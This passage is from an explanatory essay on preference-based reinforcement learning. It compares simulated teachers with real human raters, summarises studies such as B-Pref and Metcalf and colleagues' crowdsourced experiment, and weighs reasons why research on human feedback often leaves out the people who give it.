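| Stochastic | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close calls |
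| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it |

The short-sighted teacher imitates someone who mainly remembers the end of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps would carry about 65% of the weight.

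Lee and colleagues used these teachers to compare two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The other, PEBBLE, first lets the agent explore so that the teacher has varied behaviour to judge, and rescores the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that skipped questions or declared ties, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers, whose answers could be wrong.

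Teachers that made mistakes lowered the scores, but PEBBLE still did better in most of the environments. The comparison included only two algorithms, so this is weak evidence that teacher mistakes don't change rankings. More surprisingly, on the harder four-legged walking task, a teacher that skipped questions or declared ties was more useful than the oracle. An algorithm can apparently learn more when the teacher declines to choose between two nearly equal clips than when it has to pick one.

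B-Pref made simulated teachers less perfect, but they are still not much like people. The teacher that makes mistakes does so at the same rate throughout, so it doesn't simulate fatigue or learning. All six teachers judge by the true reward, so none can simulate a person who lacks a relevant fact, such as what the accounts software needs. Lee and colleagues note that other researchers could combine several flaws in one teacher.

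Many researchers didn't even go that far. Three years later, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) still described the oracle as the most common choice. *RIME* (2024) is designed to cope with noisy preferences, yet Muslimani and Taylor list it among the studies without outside participants. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates its benchmark preferences from the Bradley–Terry formula.

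### What happens when real people answer

Metcalf and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison. They collected judgements from 2,033 people in 46 countries on clips of a simulated two-legged robot learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority's answer became the label. The researchers trained one set of agents on these labels and another on an oracle's labels. In the table, a score of 1 means an agent did as well as one trained on the hand-written reward.

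| Task | People, while feedback continued | Oracle, while feedback continued | People, after the last feedback | Oracle, after the last feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human and oracle feedback worked about equally well until the final round. After that, agents trained on the oracle's answers kept improving, while those trained on people's answers fell behind, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues think people could no longer guide the agent once most clips looked roughly right. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. Agents were scored using the hand-written reward, which determined the oracle's answers but which the participants never saw, so an agent that stood in a way people liked could still lose points.

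In a separate comparison after the first round alone, people's answers produced better agents than the oracle's on all three tasks. The robot was mostly flailing at that stage, and people often said the two clips were equally good, whereas the oracle always picked a winner, however trivial the difference. This fits what Lee and colleagues saw with ties.

Agreement between people was a poor guide to how useful their answers were. It rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45, and was highest just before the agents trained on people's answers fell behind. Agents trained on the 100 pairs with the most agreement also did worse than agents trained on 100 random pairs at standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and only slightly better at running. This may be because the pairs everyone agrees on are the easy ones.

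This study used one training method, so it can't show whether testing with a scripted teacher would lead researchers to pick the wrong method. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) comes closer to showing this, because it tested several methods with both human and scripted answers. Its new method came first on average with both, and one competing method had similar results with both. Another competing method did much worse with the scripted teacher than with people, so anyone who saw only the scripted results would have underrated it.

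Two smaller studies are more reassuring. When 16 people trained agents to balance a pole, Muslimani and Taylor's method kept the advantage over PEBBLE that it had shown in simulation. In Kharyal and colleagues' study, eight people used rating scales in very different ways, but the new method still beat the older one. Agents trained on people's ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

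These results suggest that simulated teachers are reasonably reliable for finding which method is better, but less reliable for predicting how well it will work with people. The first conclusion is tentative because, in three of these papers, researchers were testing their own new method, and a method that won in simulation but failed with people would be less likely to be published.

We can't learn much about differences between people from a small study, even a careful one. Twelve of Muslimani and Taylor's 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning. They found no significant differences by gender, age or education, and took this as encouraging. But on one task, agents trained by women scored 26% lower than those trained by men on a measure of learning over the whole run (p = 0.085). With 12 people, that gap could as easily be chance as a real difference that the study was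 too small to confirm.

### Other explanations

Cost explains why researchers use simulated teachers during development, but it doesn't fully explain why so many never run even a small final test with people, or why those who do report so little about the participants.

Human factors may have been left out partly because of **inexperience**. Kaufmann and colleagues guess that the field has little practice in running user studies. This is plausible because the work is unfamiliar to people trained in machine learning. Muslimani and Taylor needed ethics approval, written instructions, a practice round and 19 in-person sessions of an hour or more to compare two algorithms on two very simple tasks.

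**Separate research communities** are another likely cause. Metz and colleagues present their framework as a bridge between machine learning and human–computer interaction, and had to search conferences in both fields to build it. Whether the division matters can be roughly tested with Muslimani and Taylor's list. Excluding the paper that appears twice, 13 of the 15 studies in robotics and human–robot interaction venues had outside participants, compared with 8 of the 28 published elsewhere, mostly at machine-learning and general AI conferences.

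This large difference between papers on the same subject shows that the practice varies with the venue, but the reason can only be inferred. Reviewers at robotics conferences may expect a user study, or researchers who already have a robot and visitors to the laboratory may find one easier to run. Different vocabulary could also contribute, since a search for "preference-based reinforcement learning" will miss work described as "interactive machine learning", but nobody seems to have measured this.

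B-Pref scores an agent trained on preferences by dividing its return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. The score doesn't reflect whether the teacher was bored, confused or willing to continue. Researchers also commonly compare methods by how many answers they need, which Kaufmann and colleagues call unfair because some questions are harder to answer than others. People who compete on a score probably put less effort into things it leaves out, though this is an inference.

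**The mathematics** may have a similar effect. The standard choice formula describes a person only by a reward function and a reliability, β, so someone who starts from it will naturally look for better ways to recover the reward from noisy answers. But Dandekar and colleagues extended the formula to include raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities, so researchers probably use the usual version more out of habit than necessity.

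Outsourcing hides information even from researchers who want it. Metcalf and colleagues used a crowdsourcing platform that kept participants anonymous, so they know how many people took part and which countries they came from, but not their ages, education or experience. These gaps aren't simply carelessness, because anonymity protects participants. Companies disclose even less. Kaufmann and colleagues could not find out how many raters had worked on ChatGPT.

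Who the raters are can matter a great deal. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an early language-model project in which freelance workers agreed with the researchers on 38% of sentiment judgements and 46% of summaries. The researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on a small subset, so some of the gap came from the task's difficulty. Confidentiality makes research on raters harder for outsiders, though whether it discourages such research is unknown.

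**The success of chatbots** is the least certain explanation. Metz and colleagues attribute the prominence of RLHF to its success with language models, and developers who could copy that method had little reason to try corrections or explanations instead. This might explain why the range of feedback stayed narrow, but it can't explain how the neglect of human factors began, because Muslimani and Taylor list studies without outside participants from 2012 and 2021, before InstructGPT appeared.

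### The case for leaving people out

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters. If people's errors are random, more data will average them out. If AI judges can replace raters, the raters' circumstances are irrelevant. And if programs can check an agent's work, people don't have to judge it.

The argument about random errors is partly right. If a teacher gives the wrong answer a fraction ε of the time, regardless of the question, they still pick the better clip more often than not. For close calls, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many answers to reach the same precision, which is 1.6 times as many when ε is 10%. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. Simulations with that error rate showed little harm in most games, but significant harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

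The kind of error seems to matter as well as the amount. In Cao and colleagues' button-pressing task, an existing method succeeded 71.8% of the time with a stochastic teacher. Another existing method succeeded only 16% of the time, as mentioned earlier, with a teacher that was wrong 10% of the time. The two tests used different methods and lengths of training, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it makes sense that confusing two nearly equal clips does less damage than rating a fall above a walk.

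Errors that people share don't average out. Metcalf and colleagues' labels were majority votes of 50 people, which should have removed most individual slips, but the agents trained on them still fell behind. Whatever caused that gap, asking another 50 people would probably not have closed it. Adding raters probably also wouldn't help if they all overestimate the agent or have never heard of the accounts software.

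AI judges are a stronger reason for leaving out human factors, since they don't get tired and can agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other. *PRIMT*, a method for training robots, uses feedback from AI models to rely less on people. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, twelve people first read 41 papers and settled their disagreements, at a cost of about €6,300 in working time. An AI model agreed with their final labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (0.606 against 0.585, on a scale where 1 is perfect), and then read the other 1,603 papers. Paying people to read those at the same rate per paper would have cost almost €250,000.

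But the AI model was trustworthy because the researchers had compared it with people and reported how many there were, their qualifications and the procedure they followed. According to their audit, papers often leave out these details when people evaluate models. Using an AI judge reduces the number of people needed but makes it more important to know who they were, because a judge accepted for matching a group of raters will probably repeat their mistakes in every training run.

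The third argument, that programs can check the work, holds for the many tasks on which developers now train agents with automatic tests. This is a good reason to collect less human feedback, but not to study it only in simulation, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain. A simulated teacher needs a true reward to base its feedback on, so researchers can test the method this way only on tasks where human feedback isn't needed and the method is least useful.

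People have to answer the questions that tests can't, such as whether the agent should have asked before changing the columns. A simulated teacher has no reward to look up for these questions, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked, what they know and how much time they have.
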